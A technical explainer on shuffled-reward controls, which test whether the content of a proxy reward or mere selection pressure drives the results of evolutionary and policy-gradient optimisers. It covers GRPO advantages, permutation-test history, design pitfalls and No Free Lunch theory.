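# Shuffled-Reward Controls: Testing Whether the Structure of a Proxy Objective Shapes What an Optimiser Produces

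## Why a better score does not show what the reward did

A shuffled-reward control is a second run of an optimisation experiment in which the optimiser receives the same reward values, but assigned to the wrong candidates. A candidate is anything the optimiser tries out, such as a picture, a way of walking for a robot, or an answer to an arithmetic problem. Researchers run this control because a rising score and good-looking products do not show whether the content of the reward produced the result, or whether any reward, or none, would have done as well. The question arises whenever people optimise a proxy objective, which is a measurable score that stands in for a quality they care about but cannot easily measure.

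Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, provide a convenient case. Artificial life is the study of computer simulations in which simple rules give rise to lifelike patterns, and finding good rules has mostly been a matter of hunches. With their method, ASAL, a researcher types a phrase such as "a caterpillar". A search program proposes settings θ for a simulation, runs it for T steps and renders the final state as a picture. CLIP, a neural network that learned to match images with text from the internet, then turns the picture and the phrase into vectors, and the similarity of the two vectors is the score. For a single phrase the search looks for

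$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \langle \mathrm{image}(\theta), \mathrm{text}(\text{phrase}) \rangle .$$

Kumar and colleagues show the resulting pictures and judge that the optimisation "works well from a qualitative perspective".

Even if the pictures score well and people see caterpillars in them, this doesn't show that the content of the score steered the search. CLIP may well have guided it by giving slightly higher scores to slightly more caterpillar-like pictures, but an optimiser acts on unequal scores whatever they mean. An evolutionary search discards some candidates and copies others, so mutations accumulate in a few surviving lines, while a learning algorithm changes a network's weights. Either process can carry the output far from where it began. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) even reports language models that improve at arithmetic when chance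 alone sets their rewards. The optimiser and its starting point might also have produced the pictures anyway. In Lenia, a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life and one of the simulation families in ASAL, the search space is centred on a solution that an earlier researcher had found, so a random walk from there could also produce creatures.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a search can produce without guidance. It recreates Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, but with vision-language models making the choices. Another version chose parents at random. On a measure of how well the collected pictures cover 1,824 everyday nouns, the random version scored 0.080, the model-guided version 0.087 and the human archive 0.089. On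 a measure of visual variety, the scores were 0.612, 0.614 and 0.681. Using the model to choose therefore closed most of the gap between the random version and the human archive in recognisable content, but almost none of it in variety. The random runs still bred each generation from selected parents, as the guided runs did. Both also started with the same kind of small picture-drawing networks, whose initial wiring makes colour follow light and dark, so even an unselected image looks somewhat coherent.

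Much of the evidence people offer for a proxy objective cannot separate these explanations. *ZapGPT* (2025) describes simulated cells that evolved under a vision-language score. It compares the score at generation 1 with the score at generation 50 and takes the significant rise (p < 0.01 at every grid size) to confirm that evolution reliably refined the behaviour. It does not include a run of the same fifty generations under an uninformative score. *ZapGPT* also measures how tightly the cells cluster, which is a better check because the score never used it directly, but this measurement comes from the same guided runs. Other studies add a baseline without search. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026), for example, compares each of seven optimised groups of simulations with three random rules. Such a baseline shows what search adds, but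 not whether the gain comes from the content of the score or from selection pressure alone.

### Evolution and policy gradients

Nearly all experiments on this question use one of two families of adaptive optimiser. An adaptive optimiser is any process that changes what it produces next based on the scores it has received so far.

An evolutionary algorithm copies a data structure, alters the copies at random, and selects some of them to reproduce more than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes the fitness function as the researcher's automated criterion for selection. For a walking robot, it might be the distance covered before a fall. Fitness is the evolutionary term for reward. The paper sorts its anecdotes into four groups, one of which contains cases where the fitness function measured something other than what the experimenter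 had in mind, a constant risk with proxies. Sep-CMA-ES, the algorithm used in the caterpillar search, is a variant that keeps a probability distribution over settings instead of a population. After each batch, it shifts the distribution towards the samples that ranked highest.

Reinforcement learning by policy gradient works on a model that produces outputs with certain probabilities. The model produces an output, receives a reward, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters so as to make that output more probable or less, in proportion to the reward. For language models a common version is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, set out compactly. The model writes a group of n answers x_1, …, x_n to the same prompt, and a checking program gives each answer a reward r_i, usually 1 for a correct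 final result and 0 otherwise. Each answer then gets an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The update is the sum

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{prompt}),$$

with θ now standing for the model's parameters. A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so. If three answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct answer gets roughly +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

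### What a shuffle keeps and what it removes

Take candidates x_1, …, x_n with rewards r_1, …, r_n, and let π be a random permutation of the numbers 1 to n. In the control, candidate x_i receives r_π(i) instead of r_i. The shuffle preserves the marginal distribution of the rewards, which is how often each value occurs. It destroys the reward structure, which is how the values are arranged over candidates (or over space, time or meaning, if the experimenter shuffles those). After the shuffle, similar pictures no longer reliably get similar scores, and the better caterpillar is no more likely than the worse one to get the higher score.

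Shuffling the rewards therefore leaves the optimiser under the same selection pressure. An evolutionary algorithm that keeps the top half of its population still keeps half. In GRPO, the mean and standard deviation of a group's rewards don't depend on their order, so shuffling within the group produces the same eight advantages, three of +1.29 and five of −0.77, though an answer may no longer get the advantage that its own reward would have given it.

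A small experiment by Singh and colleagues shows the difference in a single update. They studied a reward that gives each segment of a solution its own credit. The model finishes the solution several times from a given point, and the share of correct endings estimates how promising that point was. As a control, they shuffled these credits within each solution. With both the real and the shuffled credits, most of the update lay in directions that no reweighting of whole answers could produce. They then compared this part of the update with an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 with the real credits and −0.01 with the shuffled ones. Yet adding the real credits at low weight did not produce a better model, and accuracy stayed within three percentage points of ordinary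 GRPO after equal numbers of updates. It is therefore safer to compare the outcomes of whole runs than the directions of single updates.

Let Y be some measure of the outcome, and let Y_true, Y_shuffled and Y_none be its values after a run with the real reward, a run with the shuffled reward, and a run with no reward signal. Two differences matter:

$$\text{presence effect} = Y_{\text{shuffled}} - Y_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{structure effect} = Y_{\text{true}} - Y_{\text{shuffled}} .$$

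The structure effect and the presence effect add up to Y_true − Y_none, the overall gain that papers usually report, and the same gain can contain very different amounts of each. If the content of the reward steered the search, the structure effect is large. If any varying reward would have worked as well, the presence effect accounts for most of the gain. If the pictures would have appeared without the reward, Y_none is already high and both effects are near zero.

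The overall gain is likely to combine a presence effect and a structure effect, and the presence effect can be negative. Suppose a model answers 40% of problems correctly without training, 30% after training on shuffled rewards and 50% after training on real ones. The presence effect is −10 points and the structure effect is 20, so the overall gain is 10. The structure effect is larger than the gain because the content of the reward also offset the damage that the updates would otherwise have done. The presence effect also depends on what "no reward" means. In GRPO it means the untouched model. In evolutionary search it could mean fresh draws from the starting distribution, or breeding in which every candidate has the same number of offspring, and an experimenter has to say which. Measuring Y also requires care, especially when the model that supplied the objective does the measuring.

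### Older permutation controls

The logic is that of the randomisation test, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1935, though Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, record some dispute over the credit. Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint of the original account, considers a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to sort them. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a person who is only guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly and a 17 in 70 chance of getting at least three of each kind right. Chemists later applied the idea to formulas that predict a compound's biological activity from its measured properties. To test a formula, they scramble the activities and fit again, which is called y-randomisation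 or response scrambling. Kubinyi (2004), in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, worked with 31 compounds, 53 properties and 317,682 possible formulas, of which the best had an F value (a measure of fit) of 23.27. When he scrambled the activities but kept the properties in that formula, only 1% of runs exceeded 9.9. When he repeated the whole search after each scramble, which he insists is necessary, the 1% threshold rose to 16.0. The real formula still passes, but a large enough search can produce a good part of its fit from noise alone.

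The best-known descendant in machine learning is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* describes how they replaced the labels of a standard set of images with random ones. A network still reached 100% accuracy on the images it had trained on, but only 9.78% on new ones, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. The network could memorise the random labels because they stayed the same from one pass through the data to the next. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied similar reasoning to probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to see whether it encodes, say, parts of speech. Their control task assigns every word a fixed random tag, drawn so that each tag remains about as common as before. One probe scored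 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, while a simpler probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two look equally good on real tags alone. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity, which is 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the simpler one. Selectivity is essentially a structure effect.

Unlike earlier relabelling tests, a shuffled-reward control requires the experimenter to run the optimiser again. Relabelling Fisher's cups or Kubinyi's compounds does not change them, but an adaptive optimiser that receives shuffled rewards produces different candidates, which then earn different rewards. The experimenter therefore cannot derive the control by permuting the records of a finished run.

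This kind of control has no settled name. Papers use the terms permuted-label, random-reward and neutral control; *ReplayLens* (2026) uses "placebo", and *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) uses both "reward-shuffle" and "reward-permutation". Some of these names refer to different designs. A random-reward control draws its values from a noise distribution that the experimenter chooses, which may not match the real rewards. In a yoked control, the term used in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), a learner receives the rewards that its twin earned, regardless of what it does itself. *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* (2026), a study of human designers, describes a "goal-agnostic" reward that is as smooth and learnable as the real one but points in an arbitrary direction. "Misdirected control" is a plainer term for this design, which preserves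 the smoothness that a shuffle destroys.

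## How to build a shuffled reward

A shuffled-reward control adds a few lines of code to an existing experiment. The optimiser produces its candidates, the scoring program computes their true rewards, and the added lines permute those rewards before the optimiser receives them. The control needs at least as much compute as the real run, because the true rewards must be computed before they can be permuted. For the step-by-step credits that Singh and colleagues studied, the trial endings used 91% of all generated tokens, and a training run on shuffled credits would need just as many.

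The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the unit, which is the thing that gives up its reward and receives another. It can be a response in a group, a candidate in a population, a cell of a map, a label in a dataset, or a whole sequence of rewards.
2. Choose the strata, which are the sets within which units may exchange rewards, such as the answers to one prompt or the candidates of one generation.
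3. For each stratum, draw a permutation π uniformly at random, and let rewards stay in place when chance leaves them there. Keep the same permutation for the whole run (a frozen shuffle) or draw a new one at every update (a redrawn shuffle).
4. Give unit i the reward r_π(i), either before the optimiser normalises the rewards or after. Use the permuted values everywhere the optimiser uses the reward.
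5. Log the true and the permuted rewards side by side. Check that their histograms match, that the updates are about as large as in the real run, and that the correlation between the two sets of rewards is close to zero.

### Units and strata

Shuffling rewards among the answers to a single prompt preserves the group's advantages, but it also preserves some information about the prompt. If all eight answers are correct, the shuffle changes nothing and the model still learns nothing from that prompt. The true reward therefore still determines which prompts the model learns from. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a metric for the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group. Only these prompts can produce an update, and shuffling within groups doesn't change their share.

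Shuffling rewards across a whole batch removes the information about prompts, but it also changes the share of prompts that produce an update. Suppose a batch has eight prompts with eight answers each, and the model always solves four of the prompts and never solves the other four. Under the true reward, no prompt produces an update, because all eight of its answers get the same reward. Shuffling the rewards across all 64 answers leaves each prompt with about a 1 in 200 chance of identical rewards, so nearly every prompt in the control run produces an update.

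When an optimiser scores a population of candidates, the natural way to shuffle the reward is to permute it across candidates. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, ran such a control on two networks that start from random weights. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner trains to predict the bytes they print. A program gets a high reward if its output would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been moving. In the control, they permuted these rewards across all the programs in a round. They then measured how well the learner predicted web text, which it had never seen, in bits per byte (lower is better). The loss was 5.34 with the true reward, 5.96 with the shuffled reward, and 7.75 when random programs replaced the generator.

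Cowsik and colleagues conclude that the marginal distribution of rewards is not enough to drive progress. The structure effect of 0.62 bits supports this, but the shuffled run still achieved about three quarters of the total gain on text and a little over a third on one encoding of small photographs. Neither fraction isolates the presence effect, because the run with random programs lost the generator's other training along with its reward. The pool contains new programs, mutated copies of earlier successes, and replayed old programs, so a shuffle across the whole pool also removes any average difference in reward between these sources. Shuffling within strata defined by source would have kept that difference.

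Shuffling a dataset's labels is easy to confuse with shuffling rewards, but it can change how often the model earns a reward. *PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict how a drug changes gene activity in a cell. Part of the reward comes from predicting whether related groups of genes go up, go down or stay the same. The control permutes these labels across the training set, which preserves how often each label occurs and what the prompts look like. Suppose half the labels are "no change" and a quarter each are "up" and "down", and the model uses the words equally often and is right 80% of the time. After the permutation, it will match the label only 37.5% of the time. The shuffled version scored below a model with supervised training alone, though Wu and colleagues give no run-to-run error bars for this comparison. The lower rate of reward may account for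 some of the damage.

When the order of rewards in time matters, whole sequences can be exchanged. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) gave each simulated gambler the complete reward history of another gambler in the same condition. This preserves slow changes in the payoffs but breaks the link between a gambler's choices and rewards. Xie applied the exchange to the inputs of finished predictive models, not to training. In the condition where rewards mattered most, it raised the prediction error of the process that had generated the choices by 2.067 nats, but that of a Transformer trained to imitate the process by only 0.084. A small change in a finished model's error when rewards are shuffled is therefore poor evidence that rewards did not shape the behaviour it learned from. Shuffling rewards across the cells of a map raises a further problem, because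 neighbouring cells usually have similar rewards and only some shuffles preserve this smoothness.

Shuffling within a stratum preserves whatever its members have in common. In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate 200 language-model traders in a simulated market. The network's inputs included vectors that summarised each trader's earlier reasoning. One control exchanged these vectors only between traders on the same date, which removed what was particular to each trader but kept the day's news. A second control used the same constant vector for everyone, which removed both. The accuracy of the predicted trades, averaged over buying and selling, was 0.778 with the trader's own vectors, 0.782 with exchanged ones and 0.786 with the constant. Without the constant control, the shared news could have explained why exchanging the vectors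 did not reduce accuracy. The same reasoning applies to shuffled rewards, although these controls changed inputs.

### Frozen and redrawn shuffles

A frozen shuffle differs most from a redrawn one when training repeats the same units. If a prompt appears in every pass through the data, a frozen shuffle of the labels gives it the same wrong label each time. An optimiser can learn this wrong but stable objective, just as the image classifier of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues memorised its random labels. A redrawn shuffle gives the prompt a different reward on each pass, so the optimiser has no stable pairing to memorise.

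A single frozen shuffle may also resemble the true reward by luck. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) provides an example from outside training. It tests whether scores for the individual steps of an agent's work agree with what happens when the agent repeats the task from each step. Scores from a language-model judge had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the replays, which was above chance in a test against 10,000 permutations (p = 0.0024). Compared with one stored shuffle instead, the median margin was 0.026, with an interval that includes zero (−0.029 to 0.266). The second result depends on a single draw, but that may not be why it is weaker, because the two tests also differ in other ways, including which scores they permute.

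Researchers can often train models on a handful of frozen shuffles, though not on 10,000. *ReplayLens* uses five, each of which permutes the labels separately within 192 blocks of training data. Two of its three measures changed sign in all five fits, and the third varied around zero. With only one fit, a reader could have attributed the sign changes to that particular shuffle.

Some optimisers store old rewards and reuse them, which partly freezes a shuffle that is meant to be redrawn at every update. Cowsik and colleagues' system keeps an archive of successful programs and their rewards, and draws parents for later mutations from it. The stored rewards shrink by 3% a round. If the archive receives permuted rewards, a program that drew a high one by luck still has half of it after about 23 rounds, and has been used as a parent in the meantime. An experimenter who wants a fresh shuffle at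 every update has to shuffle the stored values as well.

### Eight responses, two correct

Suppose a language model writes eight responses to a prompt and two of them are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. For a share p of correct responses, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives centred rewards of 1 − p and −p, with variance p(1 − p).

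We then permute the eight rewards uniformly at random. Each has a 1 in 8 chance of staying in place, so on average one does. But a wrong response that receives another wrong response's zero also has the same reward as before, so on average five of the eight responses keep their original value. The two ones are equally likely to land on any of 28 pairs of responses, so there is a 1/28 chance that both correct responses keep their reward, which makes the shuffled update the same as the update from the true rewards.

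The other outcomes are that exactly one correct response keeps its reward (probability 12/28) or that neither does (15/28). The correlation between true and shuffled advantages is 1 if both keep it, 1/3 if one does and −1/3 if neither does. It is never zero in a single group, but it is zero on average:

$$\tfrac{1}{28}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{12}{28}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{15}{28}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 0 .$$

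It is tempting to improve the control by forbidding any reward to stay in place, since a reward that stays is still correct. This is a mistake in small groups. If response i may not keep its own reward, it receives one of the other seven with equal probability. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the other seven add up to −A_i, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\pi(i)} \mid \pi(i) \neq i\big] = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} A_j = -\frac{A_i}{7} .$$

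A correct response now has an expected advantage of about −0.25 and a wrong one about +0.08. Over many updates the control pushes the model weakly towards wrong answers, which makes the structure effect look larger than it is. In a group of n responses, the expected advantage is the true one multiplied by −1/(n − 1). This factor is −1/3 with four responses, and with two the control reverses the true reward. Xie also did not allow anyone to keep their own rewards, but each exchange involved 250 gamblers in one task and 50 in the other, so the factor is only −1/249 or −1/49. A milder rule, redrawing only when both correct responses keep their reward, still causes some bias, with an expected advantage −1/27 of the true one.

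Using the same permutation of positions throughout a run causes a related problem. If, say, the third response in every group always receives the reward of the fifth, the number of positions that the permutation leaves in place, f, never changes, even though the responses are new each time. The average correlation between the shuffled rewards and the true advantages is then (f − 1)/7, which is −1/7 if no position stays, zero if exactly one does, and +1/7 if two do. Only about 37% of the permutations of eight positions leave exactly one in place, so a fixed permutation usually produces rewards that are, on average, correlated with the true advantages, either positively or negatively, for the whole run. Redrawing the permutation at each update removes the problem.

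### Before or after normalisation

The order of shuffling and normalising matters only if rewards move between groups, because shuffling within a group leaves its mean and standard deviation unchanged. For example, if one prompt has one correct response out of eight and another has seven, the variance of the rewards is 0.11 within each group. If the experimenter shuffles all sixteen rewards together, the average variance within a group rises to about 0.23. An optimiser that only subtracts the mean would then receive a much stronger signal in the control than in the real run.

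Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, hides most of this for rewards of 0 and 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that with eight responses the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups, excluding groups that produce no update. The divisor can vary much more with fractional rewards. In that paper, a recommended item earns the share of people who named it. If the rewards in a group differ only because one list contains an item that 1 person in 40 named, the standard deviation is tiny, and that list receives the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One training run with such rewards diverged. Shuffling raw rewards across groups would mix large values with small ones and remove much of this amplification, so the control might be stable for reasons unrelated to the content of the reward.

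The alternative is to normalise first and then shuffle the advantages across groups. This keeps the batch's histogram of advantages exactly, but the advantages within a group may no longer add up to zero, so an update can make all eight answers to a prompt more probable, or all eight less probable. For GRPO, shuffling within groups is usually the better default.

Normalisation also determines how closely an artificial reward has to match the real one. *Shop-R1* (2025) proves that group-standardised advantages stay the same if one adds a constant to every reward or multiplies every reward by a positive number. A control for such an optimiser can therefore have a different mean and scale, as long as its distribution has the right shape. The scale may matter again if the optimiser also uses the reward for something other than advantages. The generator of Cowsik and colleagues uses its reward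 to compute advantages, to weight a term that makes it imitate good programs, and to decide which programs enter the archive. If a shuffle changed only the reward used for advantages, the true reward would still affect the imitation term and the archive.

### When the runs drift apart

At the first update, the shuffled run and the true run have the same candidates, so they have the same rewards in a different order. As the true run improves, its candidates get higher rewards and the two reward histograms separate.

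The simplest remedy is to let the shuffled run permute its own current rewards. At every update, the shuffled rewards then have the same distribution as that run's unshuffled rewards, but they don't exactly match the distribution in the true run. If each response is correct with probability 0.25, about 90% of groups of eight contain both correct and wrong responses and so produce an update. Once the true run reaches 90% accuracy, only about 57% of its groups do. If the shuffled run's accuracy meanwhile falls to 2%, only about 15% of its groups produce an update, and the control has nearly stopped training. An experimenter who then sees little change in its outputs might mistake this for robustness to noise.

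The other remedy is to run the true arm first, record its rewards, and give the shuffled arm the values from the same update in random order. Both runs then have the same reward histogram at every update, including any rise over time. However, the shuffled run's own candidates no longer influence its rewards, which brings the design close to a yoked control. Borrowed rewards are better for equalising the pressure on the optimiser, while shuffling the run's own rewards more closely imitates a scoring program that mixes up its candidates. Differences in reward levels between the runs matter less in evolutionary algorithms that use only the ranking of candidates, because selecting the best half, for example, keeps the same number of candidates however high or low the scores are.

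### Choosing the control

A shuffle is one of several ways to take something away from a reward, and each preserves something different.

| Control | Rewards the optimiser receives | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same value for every candidate | The computing effort and any penalties in the objective | All differences between candidates |
| Random | Draws from a chosen noise distribution | Variation between candidates; the marginal distribution only if the noise copies it | The pairing of rewards with candidates, and smoothness |
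| Shuffled | The true rewards in permuted order | The marginal distribution within each stratum | The pairing within each stratum, and usually smoothness |
| Yoked | The rewards of another run, in their original order | That run's marginal distribution and its course over time | The effect of a learner's output on its own rewards |
| Misdirected | A smooth score for an unrelated target | Smoothness and learnability; the marginal distribution only after rescaling | The intended target |
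| Inverted | The true reward with its order reversed | The pairing, the smoothness and the spread | The right direction |
| True | The reward as designed | Everything | Nothing |

The inverted reward is a poor baseline because it contains as much information as the true one. When Cowsik and colleagues reversed the sign of their reward, the loss on text rose to 10.62 bits per byte, although a uniform guess over all 256 byte values gives only 8. That loss is 5.28 bits higher than the true run's, a difference more than eight times the structure effect measured with the shuffle. Most of this difference measures how harmful the reversed reward was.

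Using several controls can help locate the source of an effect that a single control would miss. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) uses several to test an auxiliary task, in which an agent learns to reproduce a piece of text in addition to its ordinary training. The agent scored 69.3% with the true text, 76.0% with shuffled texts, 73.4% with random words in the same format, 61.5% with bare words and no format, and 48.9% with extra training but no such text. The true text did no better than the shuffled texts, but from that comparison alone it would have been hard to tell whether the gain came from the format or the extra computing. The other controls showed that the extra computing contributed nothing and that most of the gain did not depend on the format, since bare words gave 12.6 of the 20.4 points by which the true text beat the extra training.

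A random reward is the most common substitute for a shuffled one because it is easy to implement. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues, 2026) used one to test VISE, a method that trains a model on images without captions or labels. The model names an object and draws a box around it. Half of the reward measures how well the box follows the object when the image is rotated, cropped or flipped. The other half is 1 if the model reports that the object is visible in the original image but not after the box is blurred, and 0 otherwise. The control replaced the whole reward with a random number between 0 and 1 and kept the same images and training procedure. The paper then scored the model's captions for COCO, a standard set of photographs, using CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions.

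For the model with two billion parameters, the score was 21.54 before training, 21.38 after training on random rewards and 38.39 after training on the true ones. The pattern was the same on two other caption sets and for a model with eight billion parameters, whose COCO scores were 29.01, 29.12 and 38.49. If the random run stands in for a shuffled one, the smaller model has a presence effect of −0.16 and a structure effect of 17.01. The presence effect is too small to be meaningful, because in another experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues the untrained larger model's COCO score had a standard deviation of 0.71 across three seeds.

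Uniform noise still differs from the true reward in ways that affect training. VISE subtracts a running average from the reward but does not divide by a standard deviation, so a reward with more spread produces larger updates. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 throughout training. Half of the true reward is continuous, and the other half is all-or-nothing, depending on whether the model passes the blur test. If the continuous half is steady, the true reward's standard deviation is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and 0.11 when it passes 95% of the time. The true reward can also rise during training, unlike the noise, which has no trend. Separately, VISE tightens a penalty whenever the model moves too far from its starting point, which may have helped keep the random run near the original score.

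These mismatches are unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points, so the experiment is good evidence that the content of the reward mattered. It is weaker evidence that rewards with the true distribution would have had no effect at all. A shuffle could settle that, but VISE scores only one answer per step, so there are no other rewards in the step to swap with. One solution would be to keep the rewards from the last hundred steps and give each new answer one of these at random, which would preserve the mixture of values and any slow trend.

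### Checking that the shuffle worked

The histogram is the easiest thing to check. If a run permutes its own rewards, the sorted lists of true and permuted rewards must be identical in every stratum, and any difference is a bug. Between runs, the experimenter should compare histograms at several points in training, not just over the whole run, because a rising and a falling series can have the same overall distribution. Recording how many candidates received a different value also helps. In the example with two correct responses, an average of three out of eight do, but if nearly all responses are wrong, even a correct shuffle changes very few values.

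Equal rewards do not ensure equal updates. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* points out that the variance of the rewards describes the strength of the signal but does not alone determine the size of the gradient. Singh and colleagues add that clipping, penalties and the optimiser's rescaling can all transform the update. The experimenter should therefore log the share of prompts that produce an update and the size of the updates. Singh and colleagues included a check of this kind when they compared real and shuffled credits. In both cases, the part of the update that no reweighting of whole answers could produce made up between 0.86 and 0.95 of the update's length. The total distance a model travels during training is a less suitable check. It can differ even when the control is sound, because steps in a consistent direction add up while random ones partly cancel.

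The correlation between true and permuted rewards should be close to zero, but only within strata. In the earlier example of two prompts with one and seven correct responses, a shuffle within each group leaves the second prompt with far more reward than the first, so the correlation across all sixteen responses averages about 0.56 even when the shuffle is correct. Computing the correlation within each group and then averaging avoids this problem. For groups of eight, each correlation has a standard deviation of √(1/7) ≈ 0.38, so the average over 1,000 independent groups should lie within about 0.02 of zero. A shuffle that forbids rewards to stay in place would give an average of about −0.14, so researchers who log this value can catch the mistake before interpreting the result.

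## What an optimiser does with a shuffled objective

Once the logs show that a shuffle works, theory can predict much of what the control run should do. The prediction depends on whether the shuffle is frozen or redrawn, because only a frozen shuffle gives the optimiser a fixed objective.

### Frozen shuffles and blind search

The main result for frozen shuffles is the No Free Lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider black-box search, in which an optimiser learns about a problem only by trying candidates and seeing their scores. They take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores, and treat every function f from one to the other as a possible problem. For any two search algorithms a and b, and any number m of distinct candidates tried, they prove that

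$$\sum_f P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid f, a) = \sum_f P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid f, b),$$

where y_1, …, y_m are the scores in the order the search finds them. Averaged over all problems, no algorithm finds good scores sooner than any other. Even hill climbing does no better on average than hill descending when the goal is a maximum.

An experimenter who shuffles a reward draws only from the rearrangements of one function, not from all possible functions. This case needs the sharpened No Free Lunch theorem, which Whitley (2004), in *New Insights about No Free Lunch*, credits to a 2001 paper with Schumacher and Vose. A set of functions is closed under permutation if rearranging the scores of any function in it gives another function in the set. By the theorem, when all functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms have the same average performance if and only if the set is closed under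 permutation. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, note that all the rearrangements of a single function form such a set.

The proof for a shuffle is short. Suppose a search has tried m of N candidates. Every permutation was equally likely at the start, so every arrangement of the remaining N − m scores over the untried candidates is still equally likely, whatever the search has seen. The next score is therefore a random draw from the remaining scores, whichever candidate the search picks. In Whitley's example with three candidates and three scores, any search that tries two candidates finds the best score in four of the six arrangements.

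If n of N candidates are good enough, a control run that never evaluates the same candidate twice should need (N + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average to find one, according to a formula that Igel and Toussaint report. With 10,000 candidates, that is about 5,000 evaluations for a single best candidate and 99 for any of 100 acceptable ones. But the single best candidate is equally likely to turn up at any point from the first evaluation to the last, which gives a standard deviation of about 2,900 evaluations, so one frozen shuffle hardly tests the prediction.

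The theorem requires the experimenter to draw the permutation uniformly. Igel and Toussaint prove that algorithms perform equally on every measure only if all rearrangements of a function have the same probability. Discarding shuffles that resemble the true reward therefore breaks the condition, though only slightly in a large space. In many experiments, such as the caterpillar search with its continuous settings, nobody can list the whole space in order to permute it. An experimenter could instead give each new candidate a random draw from a list of recorded rewards, and reuse that draw if the candidate comes up again. Igel and Toussaint point out that independent draws from one distribution also make all algorithms equal on average.

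Wolpert and Macready also assume that only distinct candidates count, whereas evolutionary algorithms often evaluate copies of earlier ones. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) shows that trying every candidate once in random order does at least as well, on average, as a randomly chosen algorithm that revisits some. Even 5,000 blind draws with replacement from 10,000 candidates reach only about 3,900 different ones. If the experimenter plots scores against all evaluations, the shuffled run should fall somewhat behind blind search without repeats, but the two should agree if the scores are plotted against distinct candidates.

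In the theorem, "performance" means the shuffled scores that the search has found, not the true quality of the candidates. If those scores rise faster than in blind search, on average over many shuffles, information has probably leaked through the shuffle. But the outcome Y, which is used to compute the presence effect, need not match blind search. For example, a hill climber that starts from the known Lenia creature may produce more lifelike results than blind draws, whatever scores it receives.

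The true run can still beat blind search. Igel and Toussaint show that a set of functions is no longer closed under permutation once one limits how steeply scores may change between neighbouring candidates, or how many local minima each function may have. A researcher who expects similar pictures to get similar scores is making an assumption of this kind. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), one has no formal justification for expecting an algorithm to perform well unless one can argue that the likely problems suit it.

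### How a shuffle breaks up the landscape

Rewards assigned to candidates form what biologists call a fitness landscape, where two candidates are neighbours if they are one change apart. A candidate is a local peak if it scores higher than all its neighbours. After a frozen shuffle of distinct rewards, a candidate and its k neighbours are all equally likely to have the highest reward among them, so the candidate is a peak with probability 1/(k + 1). Pahujani and Krug (2025) use the same symmetry argument for independent random fitness values in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*.

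A ring of 12 sites, each with two neighbours, therefore has four peaks on average. A 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around, giving every site four neighbours, has about 2,000. A smooth hill on either the ring or the grid has one peak.

The number of peaks on the grid varies little, with a standard deviation of about 24. Two neighbouring sites cannot both be peaks, so, as Pahujani and Krug explain for genetic sequences, the number varies less than it would if peaks were placed independently. Counting peaks is therefore a sensitive check on a frozen shuffle. A count of only 1,700 would almost certainly mean that some smoothness had survived. Small landscapes are less predictable. Whitley sorts all 40,320 arrangements of eight values on a ring by their number of local minima, which has the same distribution as the number of peaks. The average is 8/3, but 512 of the arrangements have just one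 minimum, so about one shuffle in 80 produces a landscape with one valley and one hill.

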